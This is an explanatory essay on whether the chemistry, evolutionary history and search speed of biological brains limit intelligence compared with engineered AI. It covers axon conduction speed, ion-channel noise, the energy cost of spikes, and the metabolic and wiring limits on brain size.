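# Evolved Brains and Engineered Intelligence: How Chemistry, Evolutionary History and Search Speed Bear on the Ceiling of Intelligence

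## What does the argument claim?

Human intelligence depends on the brain, which is mostly water, fat and protein and which natural selection shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Computers now do some work that once only brains could do, but engineers build them from other materials and improve them by other methods. Physicists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much these differences affect how intelligent a system can become.

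One argument holds that chemistry, evolutionary history and search speed matter a great deal to how high intelligence can go. Brain tissue carries signals slowly, evolution could only modify brains that already existed, and each round of improvement took a generation. Engineers can choose faster materials, design from scratch and test a design within hours. On this view, human intelligence is the level evolution happened to reach on one planet, and there is no reason to think it is the highest possible.

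### How brains and computers work, and how they improve

A neuron is a cell that signals with electricity. It pumps ions (charged atoms) across its outer membrane, which keeps the inside at a negative voltage. Signals from other neurons raise or lower that voltage. If it rises past a threshold, channels in the membrane open. Sodium ions rush in and the voltage jumps, then potassium ions flow out and it falls back, all within a few milliseconds. This pulse, called an action potential or spike, travels along the axon, the neuron's output fibre. At the end of the axon, it usually releases chemicals into a narrow gap, the synapse, and these change the next neuron's voltage. Learning works largely by changing the strength of synapses. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), estimates that the brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>14</sup>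 to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, that neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, and that the whole brain runs on about 20 watts.

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts: the voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. A few transistors make a logic gate, many gates make a circuit that adds or multiplies, and a modern chip holds billions of transistors. An artificial neural network is a program that such circuits run. Its units descend from a simplified neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in the 1940s, which Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, write as

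$$S_i(t+1)=\sigma\Big(\sum_j \omega_{ij}S_j(t)-\theta_i\Big)$$

Here $S_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ is firing and 0 if it is silent, the weight $\omega_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from $j$ to $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the threshold. The function $\sigma$ equals 1 when the total in the brackets is positive and 0 otherwise. Present-day networks mostly use a more gradual function instead. The computer stores the weights as numbers in memory and does the multiplications and additions without sending anything like a spike. McCulloch and Pitts also showed that threshold units can build any Boolean logic circuit. Brains and computers therefore do not obviously differ in which logical operations they can carry out, so the argument has to rest on differences in speed, size, resource use and arrangement.

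Natural selection improves a design without a designer. Individuals in a population differ, and heritable differences that lead to more surviving offspring become more common. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes supply new variants, and small gains add up over many generations. But selection can act only on variants that arise, as the philosopher Marcel Weber points out in *Modeling the Biologically Possible*, and many gene combinations may never occur because no organism that carried them would reach adulthood. The intermediate stages matter as much as the result, because an animal with a partly modified brain still has to find food.

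Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, also proceeds by small steps, but it calculates which step to take. Training starts from more or less random weights. The program runs the network on examples and expresses its error as a single number, $L$. Calculus then gives, for each weight $w$, how much $L$ would change if $w$ changed slightly. The program adjusts all the weights together,

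$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and repeats this a great many times. A mutation, by contrast, is a blind guess, and the organism that carries it pays if the guess is bad. Note how much gradient descent leaves out, though. It sets the weights inside an architecture that people have usually chosen, on data and an error measure that people have also chosen. "Engineering" in this argument therefore covers two searches, the human one for architectures and the automatic one for weights, and they run at very different speeds.

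### Possible, reachable and reached

A design space is the set of all possible ways to build a certain kind of system, in this case one that thinks. Much of the argument depends on distinguishing the designs that physics permits, those that a given search can reach from its starting point, and those that it has actually reached.

Weber compares a flying elephant, which the laws of physics rule out, with a feathered one, which they allow. Evolution will not produce the feathered elephant, however, because the ancestors of mammals turned the shared precursor of hair and feathers into hair. To grow feathers, the elephant's lineage would have to undo that history and then repeat, almost step for step, what happened among the dinosaurs. A feathered elephant is therefore physically possible but unreachable, at least for natural selection starting from elephants. Feathers were reachable for early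 dinosaurs, so "reachable" has meaning only relative to a particular search and starting point.

Two body shapes with nearly the same measurements may be many developmental changes apart, so evolving from one to the other may not be easy. *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, a paper on how growth and development channel evolution, criticises studies of body shape that tacitly assume a lineage can evolve in every direction with equal ease.

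It is much harder to tell which designs belong where with brains. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) places cells, animals, robots, AI systems and various hybrids in diagrams with axes such as agency and computational complexity. The known systems cluster together and leave large regions empty, which the researchers attribute to evolutionary accidents, physical constraints and the limits of current design. The axes have no units, so the diagrams cannot measure how much is missing. They also don't show whether a region is empty because physics forbids such systems, because evolution had no route to them, or because nobody has tried to build them.

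"Reachable by evolution" has to mean reachable by natural selection acting on bodies, excluding whatever those bodies invent. Otherwise the argument would be empty, because evolution has in one sense already reached silicon. The forum post *Digital brains beat biological ones because diffusion is too slow* observes that evolution never produced signalling faster than that of myelinated neurons (those with a fatty insulating sheath), but did produce a species that builds computers.

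### Rees's statement of 2015

The best-known short version comes from the cosmologist Martin Rees, who was answering a question the website Edge had put to contributors about machines that think. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, Rees (2015) argued that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of "wet" brains, and that humans may already be near those limits. He wrote that these limits don't constrain silicon-based computers, whose further development could be as dramatic as the evolution from single-celled organisms to humans. He added that technology changes in an instant compared with the time Darwinian selection took to produce humanity. Rees later repeated the case almost word for word with the astrophysicist Mario Livio in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, which describes machine intelligence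 as evolving on a "faster-than-Darwinian timescale".

Rees's essay is very short, and it gives no figure for any of the limits and no mechanism behind them. "No such limits" is true if it means that silicon does not need blood sugar or have to fit through a birth canal. But silicon has its own limits, including heat and the speed of light, and showing that they are far higher would take an argument from physics. His conclusion that AI will swamp the "amount and intensity" of human thinking is also ambiguous, since ten times as many people would do more thinking without anyone being cleverer. He does not discuss designs that evolution could not reach, which are arguably the most interesting part of the case.

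The biologists Denis and Raymond Noble reject the argument's starting point. In *Water, not silicon, has to be the basis of true AI*, they hold that real intelligence must be water-based because water supplies a practically unlimited amount of the random motion that, in their view, drives creativity and thought. If they are right, the brain's wetness is an asset. But engineers can add randomness to a computer whenever they want, so the Nobles would need to show that the random motion of water molecules contributes something that other sources of noise cannot.

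### The premises and two conclusions

Spelled out, with the historical part that Rees omits, the argument runs:

1. Living tissue limits the parts of a brain: how fast they signal, how much energy they can use, how many of them fit in a skull.
2. Evolutionary history limits the designs: natural selection could reach only brains that lay at the end of an unbroken line of viable ancestors.
3. Engineering has more designs open to it, because it can use other materials and need not keep every intermediate version alive.
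4. Engineering searches through designs faster than natural selection does.
5. Therefore human intelligence is not the ceiling.

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion almost entirely from the limits on the brain's parts. He lists limits on cell count, energy, communication speed, firing rate, memory, reliability and the bandwidth of the senses, and notes that some possible systems escape some or all of them. He thinks it very likely that such systems could reason and learn much better than people do. Nick Bostrom adds advantages of software, such as the ease of copying and editing it, in a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI Impacts reproduces in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

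The claim that human intelligence is not the ceiling has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that something more intelligent than any human is possible. The strong version adds that something far more intelligent is possible and that engineers can reach it soon. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses AI+ for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His version of the argument also gives unusually explicit timescales, with human-level AI arriving within centuries and each further step taking decades at most, unless a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention intervenes.

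The weak conclusion needs very little support. It fails only if the most intelligent person who ever lived had the best mind that physics allows, which would be a great coincidence given how haphazardly genes combine. Chalmers also thinks it unlikely, on the face of it, that human processing is anywhere near the physical limits. One could accept the weak conclusion and still doubt that engineering is faster than evolution, or even that anyone will ever build a system more intelligent than humans.

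The strong conclusion needs much more, including an assumption missing from the numbered premises, that better parts and a wider choice of designs will keep increasing intelligence. They may not, just as doubling a car's horsepower does not halve the time it takes to cross a city. Chalmers relies instead on the statistician I. J. Good's idea that a machine more intelligent than its makers would also be better than they are at designing machines. For the earlier step, from human level to above it, he appeals to an "extendible method", a way of building AI that people can go on improving. LessWrong's *extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence* gives ordinary programming as a possible example, since all known software seems improvable. This is decent evidence that improvement continues past human level, but weak evidence about how far it continues.

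Engineering's advantage in search is also open to doubt. Solé and colleagues judge that, for living, embodied agents, existing engineering comes nowhere near the power of evolutionary search. They note that no artificial system resembles an organism whose many nested parts are continually replaced while it remains the same individual. One could reply that a thinking machine need not be an organism, but this supports only the claim that engineering has different designs open to it, not that it has more. It also doesn't show that those designs include better thinkers.

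### A ceiling for what?

A ceiling is the highest intelligence attainable, and it makes sense only for a named class of systems. The three that matter here are evolved brains (those within natural selection's reach), any brain made of neurons, and any physical system. Each class contains the one before it, so the ceilings can only stay level or rise. With $H$ for the most intelligent human so far, and on any single measure of intelligence,

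$$H \le C_{\text{evolved}} \le C_{\text{neurons}} \le C_{\text{physical}}$$

If history prevented evolution from reaching good designs, some brain made of neurons could be more intelligent than any brain evolution could produce, so $C_{\text{evolved}}$ is lower than $C_{\text{neurons}}$. If the limits of living tissue restrict intelligence, $C_{\text{neurons}}$ is lower than $C_{\text{physical}}$. The premises about engineering instead concern which of the systems above $H$ anyone will manage to build. The weak conclusion is only that $H$ is lower than $C_{\text{physical}}$, so a gap anywhere in the chain is enough to establish it.

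It also shows that the argument depends little on Rees's guess that humans are close to the limits of organic brains. If he is right, $H$ is close to $C_{\text{neurons}}$, and much greater intelligence would require another material. Otherwise, even brains made of neurons could be much more intelligent than ours.

### More intelligent by which measure?

All of this assumes that minds can be ranked, and people who agree on every fact may still rank them differently. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, adopts Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Carlsmith uses the word for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. He grants that these abilities form many dimensions, but replies that houses also differ along many dimensions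 and a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. The analogy works when one mind is better at nearly everything, but it doesn't help rank two minds that are each better at different things.

The definitions differ most sharply over speed. Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed alone does not count as a gain in intelligence, so for him an exact copy of a human mind that runs a thousand times faster is no more intelligent than the original. On the definition Sotala uses, the copy could well be more intelligent, because it can achieve goals by deadlines the original would miss. Sotala points out that even a 10% advantage in speed gives a mind more than an extra month every year.

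Extra hardware does not always buy speed, however. Amdahl's law, which Sotala also cites, says that if a fraction $f$ of a task can run in parallel, then $n$ processors speed it up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/n}$$

With $f=0.95$, a thousand processors make the task a little under 20 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster. Extra processors may still let a system tackle a larger problem in the same time.

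Being able to solve more problems is closer to what most people mean by intelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, distinguishes "speed" superintelligence, which does what a human does but faster, from "collective" superintelligence, which consists of many smaller minds, and "quality" superintelligence, which manages tasks humans cannot do in practice. The usual illustration of quality is the step from other animals to humans. Quality is the hardest of the three to quantify, and according to the summary, it is not obvious what multiplying it by a given factor would mean.

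Brains may do much better than machines on efficiency. A machine that solves more problems than any person but draws megawatts may well solve fewer problems per watt. Similarly, a program that beats every chess champion after practising more games than a person could play in several lifetimes is the stronger player, but it needed more examples to learn. An animal has to eat to power its brain, so selection favoured brains that use less energy, whereas an engineer with a large budget can often buy more power and data. The argument could therefore be right about the number of problems a machine can solve even if human brains remain hard to beat per watt or per example.

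## How do the materials of living tissue limit a neuron?

The ions that carry a neuron's signals move through salty water, which conducts far worse than metal. The channels that let them through the cell membrane are proteins, which take time to change shape and sometimes do so at random. Wider axons and more channels reduce these problems, but they take up space and use more energy.

### Why a spike lasts about a millisecond

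An ion channel opens when a change in the membrane's voltage pulls on charged parts of the protein and the protein changes shape. This takes time because the protein has to get over an energy barrier, and only random jostling by the molecules around it supplies the final push. In a warm-blooded animal, sodium channels open within a fraction of a millisecond and most of them then plug themselves shut, while potassium channels respond more slowly. Cold slows all of this considerably. In a simulated squid axon at 6.3 °C, the number of open sodium channels peaked about 0.3 milliseconds after the spike reached half its height, and the number of open potassium channels peaked at about 2.5 milliseconds (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007, *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*).

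A plugged sodium channel cannot open again until the voltage has fallen and the protein has reset. So for about a millisecond after a spike, no input can start another, and for a few milliseconds more, starting one takes a stronger input than usual. This recovery time, called the refractory period, keeps firing below roughly 1,000 spikes a second. Carlsmith's figure of hundreds of spikes a second is closer to the rate of fast neurons in practice.

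Most axons can't sustain even that for long. Hopper, Beswick‐Jones and Brown (2023), in *Resilience of compound action potential peaks to high‐frequency firing*, stimulated mouse optic nerves at body temperature and recorded the combined signal of thousands of axons. When one pulse followed another within about 5 milliseconds, the second response was weaker. Under steady stimulation, the signal held up to about 45 pulses a second in the largest axons, about 16 in the middle group and only 9 in the smallest. They attribute the weakening to sodium building up inside thin axons faster than the pumps can remove it. They inferred this build-up from the effect of lowering the sodium in the surrounding fluid, and did not measure it inside the axons. A nerve's signal may also weaken sooner in a dish than in a living mouse.

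### Why speed depends on width

At the front of a spike, sodium rushes in and current spreads forward inside the axon. It raises the voltage of the next stretch of membrane until the channels there open, and so on down the line. The speed depends on how far the current reaches and how long the next stretch takes to charge. For a bare axon of diameter $d$, the reach is

$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{R_m}{R_i}\cdot\frac{d}{4}}$$

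where $R_m$ is the resistance of a unit area of membrane and $R_i$ is the resistivity of the fluid inside. A wider axon gives the current an easier path forward. The charging time is $R_mC_m$, where $C_m$ is the capacitance of a unit area of membrane, and it doesn't depend on width. Speed is roughly reach divided by time, so it grows with $\sqrt d$.

Doubling the speed of a bare axon therefore takes four times the width and sixteen times the cross-section. The squid's giant axon, the extreme case, is about 0.5 mm across and conducts at about 22 m/s, according to *A computational study of the impact of inhomogeneous internodal lengths*. The rule is less certain for the finest axons. *An Optimized Structure-Function Design Principle Underlies Efficient Signaling Dynamics in Neurons* cites evidence that speed is directly proportional to width in very thin, bare vertebrate axons.

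A myelin sheath makes a spike travel much faster. It reduces both the leak of current and the charge the membrane has to store, and the spike regenerates only at gaps in the sheath. Wider axons have their gaps further apart, as *Action potential propagation and synchronisation in myelinated axons* explains, so the spike covers more distance per regeneration and speed grows roughly in proportion to the width $d$. In the model that *Simulation insights on the compound action potential in multifascicular nerves* describes, speed rises by about 4.3 m/s for each micrometre of width. A myelinated fibre about 5 µm wide would thus match the speed of the squid's giant axon, which is about a hundred times wider.

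Suppose a signal has to travel 10 cm, a plausible distance between two areas of a human brain:

| Signal | Speed | Time to cross 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Spike in a bare axon | 1 m/s | 100 ms |
| Spike in a wide myelinated axon | 30 m/s | 3.3 ms |
| Spike in the fastest nerve fibres | 120 m/s | 0.83 ms |
| Light in optical fibre | about 200,000,000 m/s | 0.0000005 ms |

Light is more than a million times faster than the best of these axons and 200 million times faster than the slowest. The 120 m/s figure also overstates how fast signals travel in the brain, because it comes from the long nerves of the body. Axons in the mammalian central nervous system are 0.1 to 10 µm wide, according to figures collected by Hopper and colleagues, and the median in human cortical white matter is only 0.6 to 1 µm. At 4.3 m/s per micrometre of width, a 1 µm fibre needs about 23 milliseconds to carry a signal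 10 cm. A fibre would have to be nearly 30 µm wide to reach 120 m/s.

The brain has no room to thicken all its axons. Faisal and Laughlin note that a cubic millimetre of grey matter can hold up to 4 km of axon, and that the local branches that form much of this wiring average 0.3 µm across. At that width, 4 km of axon fills about 0.28 mm³. Axons twice as wide would fill 1.1 mm³, more than the whole cube, and by the square-root rule they would carry signals only about 40% faster. Mitochondria, which make most of the cell's fuel, also slow signals. *Mitochondria delay action potential propagation* estimates that a mitochondrion slows a passing spike by about 36% locally in an axon 0.2 µm wide.

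Each synapse typically adds another half a millisecond to a millisecond. The arriving spike opens calcium channels, and the calcium then makes small packets of the signalling chemical fuse with the membrane. The chemical crosses the gap in only microseconds, but the receiving neuron may need several milliseconds more to reach its own threshold. Synapses alone therefore delay a signal through a chain of ten neurons by 5 to 10 milliseconds. Some neurons connect through direct pores and avoid most of this delay, but these connections are much less flexible than chemical ones.

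### Channel noise and the thinnest axon

A single ion channel is either open or closed, and voltage changes only the probability that it is open. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports that when researchers isolate one channel under a fine glass tube, it opens and closes at random, and sometimes opens when it should stay closed. A neuron gets a dependable current only by combining the currents of many channels.

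If each of $N$ channels is open with probability $p$, the average number open is $Np$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$. The noise relative to the signal is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{Np(1-p)}}{Np}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

which is the result that White, Rubinstein and Kay, in *Channel noise in neurons*, use. With $p=0.1$, a hundred channels give noise equal to 30% of the signal, and four hundred give 15%. So doubling the ratio of signal to noise takes four times the channels, and a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many. The extra channels also let in extra sodium, which the cell then has to pump out.

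In *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, Sengupta, Faisal and colleagues (2013) quantified the trade-off by simulating round cells of different sizes. At 50 spikes a second, a cell 2 µm across conveyed 1.5 bits of information per spike and one 8 µm across conveyed 3.5. The larger cell has sixteen times the membrane, and energy use rose almost in proportion to membrane area, so it used roughly sixteen times the energy to convey a little over twice the information per spike.

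Making a channel steadier also makes it harder to switch. Simon Laughlin, the neuroscientist whom Scientific American interviewed, compares the gate to a spring. Heat keeps flipping a loose spring, while a stiffer one flips less often by accident but takes more work to switch. At body temperature, the thermal energy $kT$ equals the energy a single elementary charge gains in crossing about 27 millivolts. A whole spike is only about 100 millivolts, so a channel has little margin. Betancourt (2026) concludes in *Thermal fluctuations set fundamental limits on ion channel function* that thermal fluctuations ultimately constrain neuronal computation. Transistors face the same trade-off, but they run at several hundred millivolts, which gives them much more margin.

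Noise also limits how thin an axon can be. In a very thin axon, the current through one open sodium channel changes the voltage a lot, because there is little membrane to charge and the current can flow away only along a narrow, high-resistance path. If the channel stays open long enough, it can start a spike by itself.

In 2005, Faisal, White and Laughlin calculated how thin an axon can be before noise from its ion channels disrupts communication. *Axon size matters*, a news note on their study, describes their method. Recording from real axons this thin is very difficult, so they used data from rodent cortex and squid to build a mathematical model that simulates each channel. As they made the model axon thinner, the rate of false spikes, which appear without any input, rose exponentially in both animals. Communication broke down below a diameter of about 0.08 to 0.1 µm. The same noise sets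 a minimum of about 3 µm for cell bodies.

An earlier version of the work, Faisal and Laughlin (2002), *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons*, used a simulated membrane with 60 sodium channels per square micrometre. An axon 0.1 µm wide would therefore have only about 19 channels per micrometre of length. Axons thinner than this produced more than five false spikes a second. Doubling or halving the channel densities did not remove the effect.

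The thinnest known axons are about 0.1 µm wide, which matches the predicted noise limit. This is decent evidence that noise stops axons from getting thinner, especially as the molecular machinery would fit into a narrower tube, as *Modelling the Effects of Electrical Coupling between Unmyelinated Axons of Brainstem Neurons* points out. The exact limit is less certain. Scientific American quotes Laughlin as saying that axons become impossibly noisy at 150 to 200 nanometres, about twice the width in his own papers. Part of the difference may be how many false spikes are considered tolerable, since the 2007 model already produced about one a second at 0.2 µm. The limit also assumes the sodium channels that animals have. A channel that passed less current would disturb the voltage less, so an axon with many weak channels could perhaps be thinner.

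Axons just above the minimum width work, but their spike timing is not very precise. Faisal and Laughlin sent the same input many times down a simulated axon 0.2 µm wide, the average width of the parallel fibres in the cerebellum. The scatter in spike timing grew from 0.38 milliseconds at the start to about 0.6 after 2 mm, and the information carried fell from about 3.5 bits per spike to 2.6. Fewer than 1% of spikes failed, though, and axons wider than 0.5 µm were reliable. Palmer and O'Shea (2015), in *Solving difficult problems creatively*, speculate that the noise of thin axons might even help the brain leave unpromising lines of thought, but they report no experiment to support this.

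### What a spike costs

After a spike, pumps push the sodium back out, using one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, for every three sodium ions. We can estimate the minimum number of ions from the membrane's capacitance, which is about 10<sup>-14</sup> farads per square micrometre. Changing the voltage by 0.1 volts takes 10<sup>-15</sup> coulombs per square micrometre, or about 6,000 sodium ions. A bare axon 0.3 µm wide, with branches adding up to 4 cm, has nearly 38,000 square micrometres of membrane. A spike that travels along all of it needs at least 2.4 × 10<sup>8</sup> sodium ions, and removing them takes about 8 × 10<sup>7</sup> molecules of ATP.

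Published estimates for real neurons are not far above this. *Effects of Metabolic Energy on Synaptic Transmission and Dendritic Integration* gives a range of 1.1 to 1.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> ATP per spike from several studies. At roughly 50 kilojoules per mole of ATP, that is about 10<sup>-11</sup> joules. *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* uses an older figure of 3.84 × 10<sup>8</sup>. The estimates fell because measurements showed that spikes use less energy than the early calculations assumed. A spike wastes energy when sodium flows in while potassium is flowing out, because the two currents cancel. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that sodium channels close early enough to keep total sodium entry only 25% above the theoretical minimum.

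*Sensory Adaptation in the Whisker-Mediated Tactile System* quotes Peter Lennie's much higher estimate of 2.4 × 10<sup>9</sup> ATP per spike. This is the net energy use, including the synaptic activity that a spike sets off, so it is not an estimate of the same quantity.

Natural selection can therefore do little more to reduce the energy a spike uses, as long as a spike requires charging a long membrane by a tenth of a volt. Because that energy depends on membrane area, an axon twice as wide uses about twice the energy per spike, while its spikes travel perhaps 40% faster if it is unmyelinated. Energy use also depends on the number of ion channels. An MIT News report describes a study in which larger neurons had more channels per unit of membrane in nearly every mammal examined. Human neurons had far fewer than this pattern predicts, which should reduce their energy use.

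### Why animals grow no metal wires

Copper conducts electricity tens of millions of times better than the salty fluid inside an axon. A copper wire 1 µm thick could carry a change in voltage across 10 cm in well under a microsecond, while a myelinated fibre of the same width takes about 23 milliseconds. No animal grows such wires or anything like a transistor, mainly because of the way animals build themselves.

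All the ingredients of a neuron have to be common enough for an animal to eat. Cells make thousands of kinds of protein from only 20 kinds of amino acid. A chip, by contrast, begins as silicon that a factory purifies, melts at over 1,400 °C and grows into a crystal, and machines then lay down and etch every layer. *Catalytic self-folding of 2D structures through cascading magnet reactions* explains that in this kind of manufacture the assembler holds most of the instructions, whereas in a body the parts also do the assembling. For example, a channel protein folds largely by itself, and the membrane around it holds together because its oily molecules cluster away from water.

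The parts can assemble at body temperature because the bonds between them are weak. Thermal motion keeps breaking and remaking these bonds, so a part that lands in the wrong place can come loose and bind elsewhere. *A Bio‐Inspired Perspective on Materials Sustainability* attributes the formation and disassembly of biological materials to the reversibility of such bonds. The heat that makes channels unreliable therefore also lets them assemble. Atoms in solid copper or silicon are bound much more tightly, so at 37 °C a misplaced one mostly stays where it is.

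National Geographic describes animals that weave individual metal atoms into their proteins to make harder, longer-lasting tools, so a shortage of metal is not what stops them from growing wires. A wire needs an unbroken, insulated run of metal, and the salty water in tissue tends to corrode it. Self-assembly can produce some electrical conductors, since some bacteria grow protein fibres that carry electrons over centimetres. But these fibres conduct thousands of times worse than copper, and nobody has found an animal that uses anything similar for signalling.

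Animals also have to function while they grow. A child's neurons carry signals while their axons lengthen. They can do this because the cells add new membrane and channels as the axons grow. If an axon or a channel fails, it has to be repaired in place while the rest of the brain keeps running. A chip doesn't have to work until the factory has finished it, and its owner can throw it away when it breaks.

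### Which limits would another material escape?

Only some of these limits would apply to any signalling device. No signal can travel faster than light, and a device that works amid thermal noise has to spend energy, or use many parts, to be reliable. The millisecond spike and the 120 m/s top speed, however, come from protein gates and ion currents, and ordinary electronics is far faster in both respects. The minimum width of an axon is a mixed case, because thermal noise is universal but the figure of 0.1 µm depends on the current through a sodium channel and on how close the neuron is to its threshold. Neurons lack metal wires because of how living things grow, although it is physically possible to put a wire next to a neuron.

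Rees's "no such limits" therefore holds for switching time and signal speed, but not for noise and energy. Living tissue is also not simply a worse technology than ours. The biologist Steven Vogel (2003) made this point in *Nature’s Swell, But Is It Worth Copying?*, while arguing that even ancient technology had better materials than living things do.

One advantage of living tissue is the small size of its parts. An ion channel is about 10 nanometres across, and a cell builds it from food with every atom in a specified place. Engineers have reached similar dimensions only with some of the most elaborate factories ever built. Brains also use all three dimensions. The 4 km of axon in each cubic millimetre run in every direction among the cells they connect, whereas a conventional chip keeps its transistors in a thin layer on the surface of a much thicker slab.

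A neuron's ability to repair itself may be the hardest thing about it to copy. A neuron constantly inserts new channels and removes old ones, and Yang and Prescott (2023), in *Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function*, describe how feedback keeps its average firing rate steady as this happens. If the neuron fires too much or too little for long enough, it adjusts the numbers of its different channels. Different mixtures can give the same firing rate, so other channels can often make up for the loss of one type. This has limits, because one channel usually affects several properties, and correcting one may upset another. Engineers have materials that seal their own cracks and chips with spare circuits that take over from faulty ones, but no commercial processor rebuilds its own transistors while it runs.

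## Why can a biological brain not simply grow larger?

Even if natural selection can't make neurons much faster or smaller, it can add more of them. It did so in our own genus. *From fossils to mind* gives an average braincase volume of about 600 cm³ for *Homo habilis* and 1,350 cm³ for people today. But extra neurons need food, blood and connections, and a larger brain takes longer to grow. Some of these demands depend on how our ancestors lived, and others on how a primate brain is laid out.

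### Food

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. In other primates, the brain's share of energy is closer to 9%. *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* (Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel, 2012) builds on an earlier finding that primate and rodent brains use about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, whatever the brain's size. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain need about 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts, close to the usual estimate of 20 watts.

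They then calculated how long a primate on a raw diet would have to feed each day to support a given body and brain. For an animal of $M$ kilograms with $N$ billion neurons, the feeding time $h$ in hours satisfies

$$h\times 25.35\,M^{0.526}=70\,M^{0.75}+6N$$

The left side is the energy the animal takes in, and the right side is the energy its body and brain use. The body's needs grow faster with $M$ than hourly intake does, so a primate can't solve the problem by growing bigger. A 70 kg human would take in about 237 kilocalories an hour and need about 2,210 a day, so it would have to feed for 9.3 hours a day. Gorillas average almost 8 hours and reach about 10 in hard conditions. A gorilla whose brain made up 2% of its body would have another 122 billion neurons and need more than two extra hours of feeding a day.

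A primate that fed for 10 hours a day could support at most 113 billion neurons, and only if it weighed 64 kg or less. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that *Homo erectus* and later humans probably could not have fed their brains on raw food, and that cooking removed the limit by raising the energy they got per hour of feeding.

The intake formula is the weak part of this calculation. It was derived by dividing each species' predicted energy needs by the hours it actually spends feeding, so the good match with the feeding times of living apes is partly built in. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* also objects that the formula is based on primates that eat mostly plants or fruit, and ignores the meat and fat that early humans may have eaten. Cooking may therefore not have been necessary for the human brain to expand.

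On either account, energy gained per hour of feeding limited brain size, and that depends heavily on diet. Doubling the number of neurons in a human brain would take another 516 kilocalories a day, about the amount in 140 grams of dry rice. On the apes' diet, a person with that many neurons would have to feed for 11.5 hours a day.

### Childhood, birth and heat

The brain takes its largest share of the body's energy early in life. According to Scientific American, a newborn's brain uses about 65% of the baby's energy at rest, which the mother has to supply. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports good support, at least among apes and humans, for the idea that a mother's energy supply limits how large her offspring's brain can grow.

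A large head also has to pass through a pelvis adapted to walking upright. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, doubts that this limits brain size. As primates evolved larger brains, they also evolved single births, longer development after birth and more room for the baby to pass through. One drawback of a larger brain is then that children develop slowly and start reproducing later. Hofman notes that the human brain more than tripled in size over 2.5 million years, while the human lifespan is thought to have doubled.

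Heat seems to be a smaller problem than one might expect, because blood carries most of it away. If a brain lost heat only through the scalp, it would overheat as it grew, since it produces heat throughout its volume, and volume grows faster than surface area. Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick (1995), in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, calculated how much room the blood vessels would need. Blood fills about a fourteenth of a human brain, and this fraction roughly doubles each time the brain's radius doubles. After three doublings, vessels would take up about half the space, but the remaining tissue would still have some 250 times the volume of today's brain. Cochrane and his colleagues assumed that the brain gives off 50 watts, more than twice the usual estimate, so they probably overstated the heat problem.

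### Wiring and delay

A network of $U$ units needs $U(U-1)$ fibres if each unit sends a separate one to every other unit. A thousand units need 999,000 fibres, and two thousand need about four times as many. No large brain is wired like this. Hofman estimates that each module in the human cortex connects directly to about a thousand others, so a signal can get from any module to any other in about two steps.

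Wiring takes up a larger share of larger brains. Grey matter contains the cell bodies and local connections, and white matter contains the long, mostly myelinated axons. Hofman found that in monkeys, apes and humans, grey matter grows almost in proportion to brain volume $V$, as $V^{0.985}$, while white matter grows as $V^{1.241}$. Doubling brain volume therefore multiplies white matter by about 2.4. White matter takes up 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a human's.

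Even this growth does not keep a large brain as well connected as a small one. The corpus callosum is the bundle of axons between the two halves of the brain. If it grew enough to keep both connectivity and delay constant, the neuroscientist Jan Karbowski told Scientific American, it would push the halves apart so quickly that the longer distances would cancel the gain. Larger brains instead connect a smaller fraction of their neurons directly and divide the work among more specialised areas.

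Bostrom gives a simple example of how delay limits size, in the passage that AI Impacts reproduces. Suppose a signal must be able to travel between any two points in a brain and back within 10 milliseconds. It then has 5 milliseconds each way, so a spherical brain can be no wider than the signal travels in that time. With speed $v$ and round-trip time $T$, the largest volume is

$$V=\frac{\pi}{6}\left(\frac{vT}{2}\right)^3$$

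| Signal | Speed | Greatest width | Greatest volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike in a 1 µm myelinated axon | 4.3 m/s | 2.2 cm | 5 cm³ |
| Spike in the fastest nerve fibres | 120 m/s | 60 cm | 0.11 m³ |
| Signal at 0.7 of light speed | 210,000 km/s | 1,050 km | 6.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> m³ |
| Light in a vacuum | 300,000 km/s | 1,500 km | 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> m³ |

Bostrom quotes the full speed of light, but his volume for the electronic system, 6.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> cubic metres (about the size of a dwarf planet), fits signals at 0.7 of that speed, which is typical of cables and optical fibre. Light in a vacuum would allow about three times the volume. The difference hardly matters, because either figure is about eighteen orders of magnitude larger than the biological one.

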